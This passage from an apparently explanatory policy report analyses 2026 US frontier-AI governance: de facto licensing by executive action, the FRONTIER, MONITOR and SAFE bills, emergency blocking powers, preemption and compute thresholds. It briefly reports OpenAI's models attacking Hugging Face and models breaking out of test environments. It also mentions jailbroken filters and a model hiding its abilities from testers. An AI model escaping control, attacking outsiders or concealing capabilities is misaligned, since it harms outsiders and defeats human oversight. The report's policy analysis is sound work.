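Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's actions over the summer amount to a licensing system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August, he writes that Trump has taken control of which standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use them. Several steps together created this system. The executive order set up a review, the action against Anthropic showed what the government could do to a company, and OpenAI then accepted a request that no law required it to accept.

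The practice did go well beyond the order:

| | Executive Order 14409 | Practice in June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A classified threshold of cyber ability | A reported jailbreak of Fable 5; GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" ability, according to an unnamed source |
| What the government can ask for | Up to 30 days' access before a release to trusted partners | The suspension of models already on sale; a public launch put off until clearance |
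| Who decides | The NSA director sets the threshold, and the developer decides whether to take part | The Commerce Department, with White House offices also involved for GPT-5.6 |
| If the developer refuses | No penalty | Export controls, as a possible threat |

The last row is the weakest part of Conner's case, because no published document shows that officials threatened OpenAI. Conner calls the export controls an implicit threat to every future model, and OpenAI can hardly have ignored what had just happened to its rival. But according to the Axios source, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models. OpenAI may have cooperated because it feared the same treatment, wanted good relations with the government, or shared the concern about hacking.

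A rule can still work like a licence without an explicit threat. OpenAI wanted to launch but waited until officials agreed, then announced the launch. Sheehan called China's filing system a kind of licensing for the same reason. The American version was narrower, covering a few models with unusual cyber abilities, but it was also less predictable.

Conner worries most about abuse. In one hypothetical case, a president secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. In another, he holds up one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family has invested. A public rule would make such favouritism easier to detect, because a rejected company could point to a competitor that was approved despite a worse result on the same test.

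He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic takes a similar position. On the day of the suspension, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

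### What the law allows

Conner calls the directive against Anthropic a stark contradiction of the clause that rules out licensing. That is fair as a political criticism, but the legal conflict is less clear. The clause says only that one section of the order does not authorise a licence. It does not forbid the Commerce Department to use other powers, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal authority. If the Export Control Reform Act allowed the directive, the order did not prevent it.

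It is less clear whether the Act allowed the controls. The power Just Security describes concerns weapons of mass destruction, while the only danger Anthropic heard about was a way of finding software flaws. Commerce may have made a finding that connects the two or relied on a different provision, but outsiders cannot check without the letter. No court has ruled, since Anthropic complied and the controls ended after 18 days.

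Developers would also have trouble enforcing the order's limits, because the order states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If officials kept a model for 60 days, the developer could not sue on the ground that the order's limit is 30. Separate constitutional limits on licensing AI models would apply even to a system that Congress had approved.

### The administration's defence

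The administration's formal answer is that participation is voluntary and the order rules out a licence. Its better argument is that by June at least two companies had models with hacking abilities that earlier rules had not anticipated, and the order's official policy is to promote innovation while protecting the country's computer systems. The unnamed source on GPT-5.6 insisted that officials had not suddenly become heavier-handed and only wanted adequate safeguards on models that capable.

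The results give this some support. The government restricted each model for less than three weeks. During that time, Anthropic tightened a safeguard and OpenAI used the preview to continue testing. A licensing agency of the kind proposed in 2023 would probably have taken longer, and would have examined many models that posed no such danger. After the controls ended, Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Reuters that there now appeared to be a process for American models. He was less sure what the administration would do about equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards, which its agreements with American companies do not cover.

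The defence is a weaker justification for keeping the process secret. Even a short delay harms a company that cannot predict it. Anthropic lost its newest product three days after launch and received no written reasons. Altman told staff that the arrangement for GPT-5.6 was not OpenAI's "preferred long term model".

The administration's own opposition to regulation caused part of the difficulty. Just Security points out that unless the government accepts broader safety rules, Commerce may be able to issue only private directives to one company at a time. In late September Trump still opposed federal legislation, although members of both parties had begun writing bills to replace this practice with a statute.

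## The bills before the United States Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had written three bills to replace the administration's improvised control of new models with a statute. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had revised her FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations for advanced AI, and would allow the government to block dangerous models.

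The bills differ most in how they treat a model whose safety is in doubt. MONITOR would keep it off the market until the government approved it. FRONTIER would let the company release it unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent risk of catastrophe. SAFE would put government testers inside the company and hold the model to federal standards.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

FRONTIER began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released in June. The draft also covered cybersecurity and the energy efficiency of data centres, among other subjects, and would have given CAISI a statutory basis, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft's release, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its rules for frontier models as a separate bill, with four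 cosponsors from both parties. The LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this fast for Congress.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier has the duties of the one below it and some of its own:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
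| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report regularly on the risks of internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire an independent verification organisation for continuous assessment |

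Roughly five companies would be in the top tier. A developer has to exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a laboratory that spent $12 billion in three years without selling anything would stay in the lowest tier and would not need a safety framework. Officials could raise the thresholds but could not lower them, even if smaller models became dangerous.

Under the registration duty, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file. The statement covers only facts such as the developer's addresses, main owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject it, so registration is not a licence.

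FRONTIER has stricter incident reporting rules than California's SB 53. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident, and theft of a model's weights or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not cover, would probably count as a loss of control under FRONTIER, although the bill does not define the term.

The bill would also require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks within 180 days. These could rule out the vague promises that SB 53 allows, but the bill does not specify how much risk is too much.

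Breaching the reporting and auditing duties could cost a company up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A breach that lasted a year could therefore cost up to $365 million, more than a fifth of annual revenue for a company with about $1.7 billion a year, just above the top tier's revenue threshold. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* contrasted the June draft's penalties with those in the state laws, which are capped at $1 million to $3 million.

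### Independent verification organisations

The yearly audit would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. Independent verification organisations would have to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The Commerce Department would license these organisations, and the largest developers would hire them.

The bill defines the standard that the verifier applies. A company must reduce a model's catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model could pass. Many people would reject that trade-off, especially because the company and its customers would get much of the benefit while strangers could suffer the damage. The calculation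 also depends on the probability of catastrophe, which no one yet knows how to estimate well.

The assessment would work as follows:

1. The company gives the verifier access to its staff, systems and unredacted records.
2. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot negotiate over the findings before officials see them.
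3. The company has 14 days to explain how it will act on the recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a redacted version and sends officials a response that includes the verifier's opinion.

If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must report this within seven days. It must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. But a company would not need the verifier's approval before a release. The bill penalises a company that fails to respond to the recommendations, though it does not plainly require the company to adopt them.

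Supporters prefer private verifiers because nobody yet knows which tests to use. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, gives this as the reason not to leave the work to CAISI alone. Each licence applicant would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. Several methods could then compete, and officials would not have to write one test into a rule that might soon be outdated. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

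A market with about five customers may not be very competitive. A verifier that lost one contract could lose a large part of its income, so it would have a reason to keep its client happy. The bill addresses this with rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly report by Congress's audit office on whether the verifiers are independent.

The bill provides less clearly for Freedman's other condition, accountability. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe unless the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, and the plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that carelessly approved a model would owe nothing if the model caused $50 billion in property damage. But the Under Secretary would have to revoke the verifier's licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. Verifiers would have a good reason to put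 their doubts in writing, because revocation would not be mandatory if the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

The trade group NetChoice objects that the audits and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July text lets companies impose narrow security rules on a verifier and requires the verifier to disclose any serious limit on its access.

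The government office in charge may be a bigger problem. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, points out that the July bill never mentions CAISI and gives nearly all the work to the new Under Secretary. The bill creates this post in its list of definitions. It includes no budget for the office, and company fees would pay only for the register. Sexton argues that the country needs a properly funded CAISI whether the government or private organisations examine the models, because somebody has to supervise the private examiners.

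Verification would also start late. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable one getting its licence. If officials used all 180 days, no company would have to hire a verifier until at least 18 months after the bill became law.

### The emergency power

The bill's emergency power has no such delay. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

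The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
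- evade the control of its developer or user

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. Unless the danger was too urgent, the company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand. The company could request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

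A provisional order lasts 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. That order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Courts could not review a provisional order before the final order is issued, except on constitutional grounds. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days, so the government could impose similar restrictions for that long under FRONTIER without ordinary court review. The company would at least receive the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, which Anthropic said it did not get.

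The penalty for violating an emergency order is up to $10 million per violation per day, much higher than the penalty for a late report. Someone who violates an order wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent part of what happened in the summer of 2026. But if an official cited a smaller danger, such as ordinary hacking, the clause would not clearly apply, and the company could face an order with fewer protections.

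### Trahan's revision

On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups sent the Senate's leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Their three main demands were that the government set binding safety standards, that independent auditors be required to examine advanced models, and that states keep the right to pass stronger laws.

The July version of FRONTIER satisfied only the demand for independent audits. Trahan's revised version keeps the independent verifiers and the government's power to block dangerous models, and it also leaves stronger state laws in force. It still has no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills.

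Obernolte, who had been the bill's Republican leader, has not formally joined the revised version, although Trahan has said that they are still talking.

### The MONITOR Act

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act as part of a larger package on AI safety, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, as Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023. Independent verification organisations would examine the model, but the government could refuse approval.

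Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. A statute would still improve on requests and private letters if it applied the same procedure to every developer. Its effect on companies would depend heavily on how long the regulator could take. China's rules set no deadline for clearance, and Apple waited 17 months there.

In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in that direction.

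### The SAFE AI Act

Beyer and Jacobs are Democrats, and Maloy is a Republican from Utah. They released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments".

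Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. If this rule had applied in July 2026, Hugging Face would have had a clearer claim against OpenAI. Such liability gives developers a reason to prevent accidents that government testers overlook.

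SAFE is the first of these bills to directly address the pace of AI development. Under it, CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models improve or on the resources they put into building them. It could also require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people.

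CAISI would have to choose what to limit. Computing power is fairly easy to count but doesn't reflect improvements from better algorithms, and OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how to measure capabilities.

Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the Secretary's power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, most of companies' duties would begin in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. Writing federal standards and placing qualified testers in every frontier company would take time, particularly for a body as small as CAISI.

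The table compares the bills. For FRONTIER it uses the July text, with Trahan's change on state laws.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties depend on revenue and spending | Release of an advanced model | Internal use or release of a frontier model |
| Tester | Independent verification organisations, for the largest developers | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
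| Who may block | Commerce Secretary | The government, by refusing approval | Commerce Secretary |
| On what finding | Imminent catastrophic risk | No finding of danger needed: a model without approval stays off the market | Unacceptable danger; serious and immediate danger for an emergency order |
| Court review | Final orders, in the federal courts in Washington | Ordinary review of agency decisions, unless the law provides otherwise | The sponsors promise due process; ordinary review, unless the law provides otherwise |
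| State laws | July: overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incidents; revised: stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive |

### One model under three bills

Suppose one of the five largest developers trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and the model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer wants its staff to start using the model in April and plans to sell it from June. Its filters block most requests for help with attacks, but testers have found several ways around them, and nobody knows how much damage an attacker could do.

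Under FRONTIER, staff could start using the model in April, although the verifier's assessment would cover this internal use. In June the company could publish its report and release the model on the same day. If the verifier thought the filters were too weak, it would recommend better ones, and the company could keep selling the model while preparing a response.

The Secretary could stop the release only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The company might argue, as Anthropic did over Fable 5, that weaker models already on the market give attackers the same help. If the argument held, the model's help would be publicly available and so would not count towards the finding. The government could still rely on the risk of the model carrying out an attack without human oversight.

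MONITOR would keep the model off the market in June unless the government approved it. The regulator could withhold approval until the filters improved, without having to prove that a catastrophe was close. But requiring approval before release would not by itself prevent the staff from using the model in April, when it could already escape from the company's systems.

SAFE would bring in the government's testers before April. If the model did not meet the federal standards, the company would have to improve it or its safeguards. If the company went ahead and the model attacked an outsider, the company would be liable. However, most of these protections would be missing during the bill's first 18 months, so the government would have to rely on an emergency order.

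If the developer used better algorithms and needed only 8 × 10^25 operations, the model would be just as dangerous, but FRONTIER's emergency power would not apply because the model would fall below the July text's threshold. This is realistic because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires. According to Kaplan's account in December, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

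### Anthropic's draft and the test for blocking a model

On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. It would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

AI safety advocates widely criticised the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than FRONTIER and thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of safety. He argues that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now, and that passing a weak law could prevent Congress from passing a stronger one later.

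The first of these arguments makes sense in light of the summer's events. In June the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market without publishing a finding of an imminent catastrophe. If a new law let officials block models only in such an emergency, they would lose some of the power they had just used.

The draft was also narrower than Amodei's public proposal in June, which would have let the government block a model whose risks it found unacceptable after an outside test. A risk can be unacceptable without being imminent, for example if a model could help a small group develop a pathogen over two years.

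Anthropic had some reason to want a demanding test after the suspension of Fable 5, because a vague test would make it easier for officials to impose another suspension or punish a company they disliked. But a test based on a fixed number of casualties gives less certainty than it seems to, because officials would still have to predict what people will do with a model.

The dispute over the legal test also affects FRONTIER. Its emergency power uses nearly the same figures as Anthropic's draft and also requires an imminent risk, so Hashim's claim that FRONTIER is much stronger must rest mainly on its other provisions. FRONTIER defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A court might require only that the risk exist now, even if the disaster could be years away, or it might require the disaster itself to be close. Under the second reading, the Secretary could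 do little about a model that helps people with slow, secret work on a weapon.

The evidence may also be inconclusive under any version of the test. When Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 would help people make a biological weapon, it added safeguards as a precaution. A government that had to prove an imminent catastrophe could not have required those safeguards on the same evidence. MONITOR's approval rule would let the government require them, but officials could also use the same uncertainty to hold back a harmless model.

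### Other bills and drafts

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who proposed a licensing body in 2023, later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers that did not comply would face daily fines. The government would do the testing itself, as under SAFE, but in a department that already handles nuclear weapons research.

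The AI Kill Switch Act is closer to FRONTIER's emergency power. Its sponsors introduced it in the House in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and it would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The power to shut down a model is most useful while the developer still controls every copy. Senator John Kennedy planned his own kill switch bill for September, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

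A bill to create an AI Safety Board would have given the board 45 days' access to models, but Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it. Another proposal, published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. The proposal defines a frontier model as one whose capabilities, including those it could have after modification, pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. That definition could cover the efficient model that FRONTIER misses, but a developer could not use a count of operations to tell whether a model meets it.

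In September a draft in the Senate Commerce Committee included a duty of care. Such a duty requires a developer to take reasonable precautions and leaves others, often a court, to decide whether it did. The duty can cover new dangers without a new law, but companies may not know in advance which precautions are enough. Opponents of California's SB 1047 made the same complaint about its reasonable care requirement.

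### The dispute over preemption

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Congress fought over preemption before any of the new bills appeared. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

In June 2026, a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act again proposed preempting state AI laws, for a period of three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Some Republicans also objected, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington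 Examiner).

Preemption appeals to AI companies because they sell the same model across the country. If each state demanded different tests and reports, a company might have to write several versions of the same document, and one state could in practice set the rules for everyone. A national regulator could also use classified information that a state cannot get.

For frontier models, though, the burden of conflicting laws is still small. California, New York and Illinois modelled their laws on one another, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents has usually also met California's 15-day deadline. Critics worry more that Congress might pass a weak law and then leave it unchanged for years. States could no longer correct its mistakes, and Congress would lose the chance to learn from their experiments.

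FRONTIER's July version narrowed the preemption to disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own agencies. According to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticised the June draft. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, also says in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that the revised clause answers the earlier fears.

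The clause would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in these three areas. Its effect on older laws is less clear. The word "new" might suggest that they would survive, but the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets.

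The July bill would have replaced some of these state rules with stronger ones. It would have given all frontier developers 72 hours to report an incident and required every large one to get an outside audit. But it would also have prevented states from setting a shorter deadline or requiring a better audit. States also could not have required outside approval before release, because the clause covers certification and similar requirements. The bill did not clearly prevent states from adopting a direct ban on dangerous releases like the one in SB 1047.

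None of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws. Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Leaving state laws in place weakens one of the industry's reasons to support a federal law, because companies would have to follow both.

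### Prospects after the November elections

Congress had not come close to passing any of these bills. By 17 September, committees had approved eleven AI bills that year, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That month, the July version of FRONTIER was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The Senate had not scheduled a vote on the Kennedy, Hawley or Sanders proposals.

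Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. This is a minor setback for a draft that is only days old, and it gives Trahan and Schiff a chance to bring their proposals before committees led by their own party.

A Democratic majority still needs President Trump's signature or two thirds of both houses to override a veto. Trump opposed federal legislation in late September, although the Accord he signed that month left open the possibility that its measures would eventually become law. Republican votes will therefore matter even in a Democratic Congress. Of the three bills, only SAFE has a Republican sponsor, and so far Maloy is the only Republican sponsoring it.

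## What brings a model under the rules

Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, coverage depends first on the number of operations used in training and then on the developer's revenue and spending. Executive Order 14409 relies on a secret test of hacking ability, and the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to designate a model itself. Bommasani and colleagues suggest comparing such triggers by how early they can be known, how hard they are to measure and whether outsiders can verify them. As a warning, they cite an earlier New York rule on AI. Companies decided for themselves whether it applied to them, and few visibly complied.

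The table also considers how a developer could avoid each trigger and how well the trigger tracks danger.

| Trigger | When the developer knows | Cost of checking | How to avoid it | Link with danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Low, with access to data-centre records | More efficient training; copying a larger model's abilities | Loose, and weaker as algorithms improve |
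| Company revenue or spending | Usually before training | Low, from the accounts | Staying small; spreading money among affiliates | Indirect: it shows who can afford a frontier model |
| Tested capability | During or after training | High, because it takes specialists | Weak tests; a model that hides its ability | Close, for the dangers tested |
| Designation by an official | When the official decides | Depends on the evidence required | Lobbying, lawsuits, withholding facts | As good as the official's evidence |

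### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate the compute for a planned training run with one line of arithmetic:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

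6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

A model trained with more than 10^25 but fewer than 10^26 operations is above the European threshold and below the American one. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission, but California's SB 53 would not treat it as a frontier model.

Someone with access to the data centre can check the figure from the hardware. Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40% of top speed. They perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second in total and need about 104 days for the run. If the developer reported only 10^25 operations, it would have to explain what the chips did for the other 75 days.

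The formula counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token, and sparse models use only a small part of their network at a time. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, the total would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning after pretraining, which SB 53 includes in its count.

### Why a fixed threshold ages

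*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations takes about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. The tenfold gap between the American and European thresholds equals about 15 months of progress. An ability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would take fewer than the European threshold by around January 2027.

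These sums are rough, and the two-year figure may be too low because it assumes that the improvements work equally well in a run one thirty-sixth the size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25.

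As computing gets cheaper, a threshold can also come to cover ordinary companies that legislators didn't intend to regulate. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's draft bill, which set the threshold at 10^25, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A model that a start-up trains above the threshold in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same compute today. Whether it needs supervision depends on whether its abilities are still dangerous by then. Software companies may have fixed the flaws that such a model can find, but defences against a new pathogen could take longer.

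Somebody therefore has to keep updating the threshold. In 2024 the California Legislature wanted officials to update SB 1047's definition of a covered model every year. According to a California Assembly analysis, a 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. The law Newsom signed only requires a state department to advise legislators on changes. The European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new law.

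A definition can also be relative, as when Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best. No one has to revise this definition as systems improve, but a developer may not know before training where its model will rank. The definition also stops covering a model that falls more than a year behind, although a model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer because a better one exists. The California Legislature recognises this problem in *California SB 53* (2025), which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

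### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and many used considerably fewer operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on LessWrong, Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The later stages of training therefore do not push these models over SB 53's threshold.

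A single model trained with more than 10^26 operations brings its developer under SB 53. In a reply to the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than that and some of its Opus models less. If he is right, Anthropic must publish a safety framework and follow it, but SB 53 does not require transparency reports for the Opus models below the threshold. New York's act will have the same gap, because it uses the same threshold. An equally efficient competitor that never crossed 10^26 would have no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue. The emergency power in FRONTIER's July text has the same limit.

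The European threshold of 10^25 operations works better for now. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects a threshold at that level to bring more Claude models under regulation, so some of them probably fall between the two thresholds. But if Anthropic trained a Claude model with 5 × 10^25 operations in 2026, another developer could match it a year later with about 8 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold too.

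According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish also blames the 10^26 threshold for leaving the attack on Hugging Face outside regulation. The threshold can be only part of the explanation, since SB 53's list of incidents probably excluded the attack anyway.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for models from large developers. McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, it is hard to dismiss the proposal as a way to burden rivals. But he does not know its competitors' figures, which most companies keep secret.

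The disclosure also weakens an argument against the lower threshold. On 30 November Sacks said that the leading models used roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the proposed 10^25, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He may be right about the very largest models, but some Claude models that were at the frontier were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold.

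### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that regulators should use training compute to choose which models to examine more closely, but not to decide which safeguards a model needs. More compute tends to produce more capable models, and a regulator can learn the amount early and check it cheaply. A university group that trains only small models can tell that the rule doesn't apply to it without testing them.

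Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed compute threshold. Smaller models often beat larger ones, and better data or training methods can make up for less compute. She suggests adjusting thresholds as the field changes and measuring risk by combining compute with other evidence.

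Events have mostly supported Hooker's criticism of fixed thresholds. OpenAI's o1-mini was early evidence, but it was a small model that did well at mathematics and coding. Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence because it shows that frontier models can fall below the threshold American legislators chose to define the frontier.

Heim and Koessler's narrower proposal still makes sense, provided the threshold is low enough. A filter should err towards including too many models, because a harmless model that is included only goes through an unnecessary assessment, while a dangerous one that is missed is not assessed. The 10^26 threshold now errs towards including too few. Bommasani and colleagues had similarly concluded in 2025 that compute may work best as a cheap first screen and should not be the only trigger.

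If rules apply before a model is trained, a regulator can base them only on compute or on the developer's plans, earlier models and finances.

### Distillation and computing at the time of use

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses its answers to train a small model with 40 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. By the formula, training the small model takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations. That is below both thresholds, but the small model may have learned much of what the large one can do.

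When a small model is distilled from a large one, meaning it is trained on the large model's answers, regulators could add the compute used to train the large model to the small model's total. Every model distilled from a frontier model would then count as a frontier model, even a tiny one that only summarises emails. Regulators could instead count only the operations used to generate the answers, but that total might be small. Bommasani and colleagues list distillation and artificially generated training data among the practices that make compute hard to count.

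A second gap opens after training, because a model often does better with more computing power during use. Claude Mythos Preview did so in AISI's tests, which used up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. For the model with 400 billion parameters, 100 million tokens would take 8 × 10^19 operations, or about two millionths of its training compute. An attacker could make a thousand attempts of that length with about 0.2% of the compute used in training. This use would not change the training compute the developer reported.

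Testers can address the problem by giving a model plenty of time and tools when they measure what it can do. Counting users' computing toward the threshold would not solve it, because a popular model that only answers simple questions would soon exceed the threshold.

### Triggers based on the company

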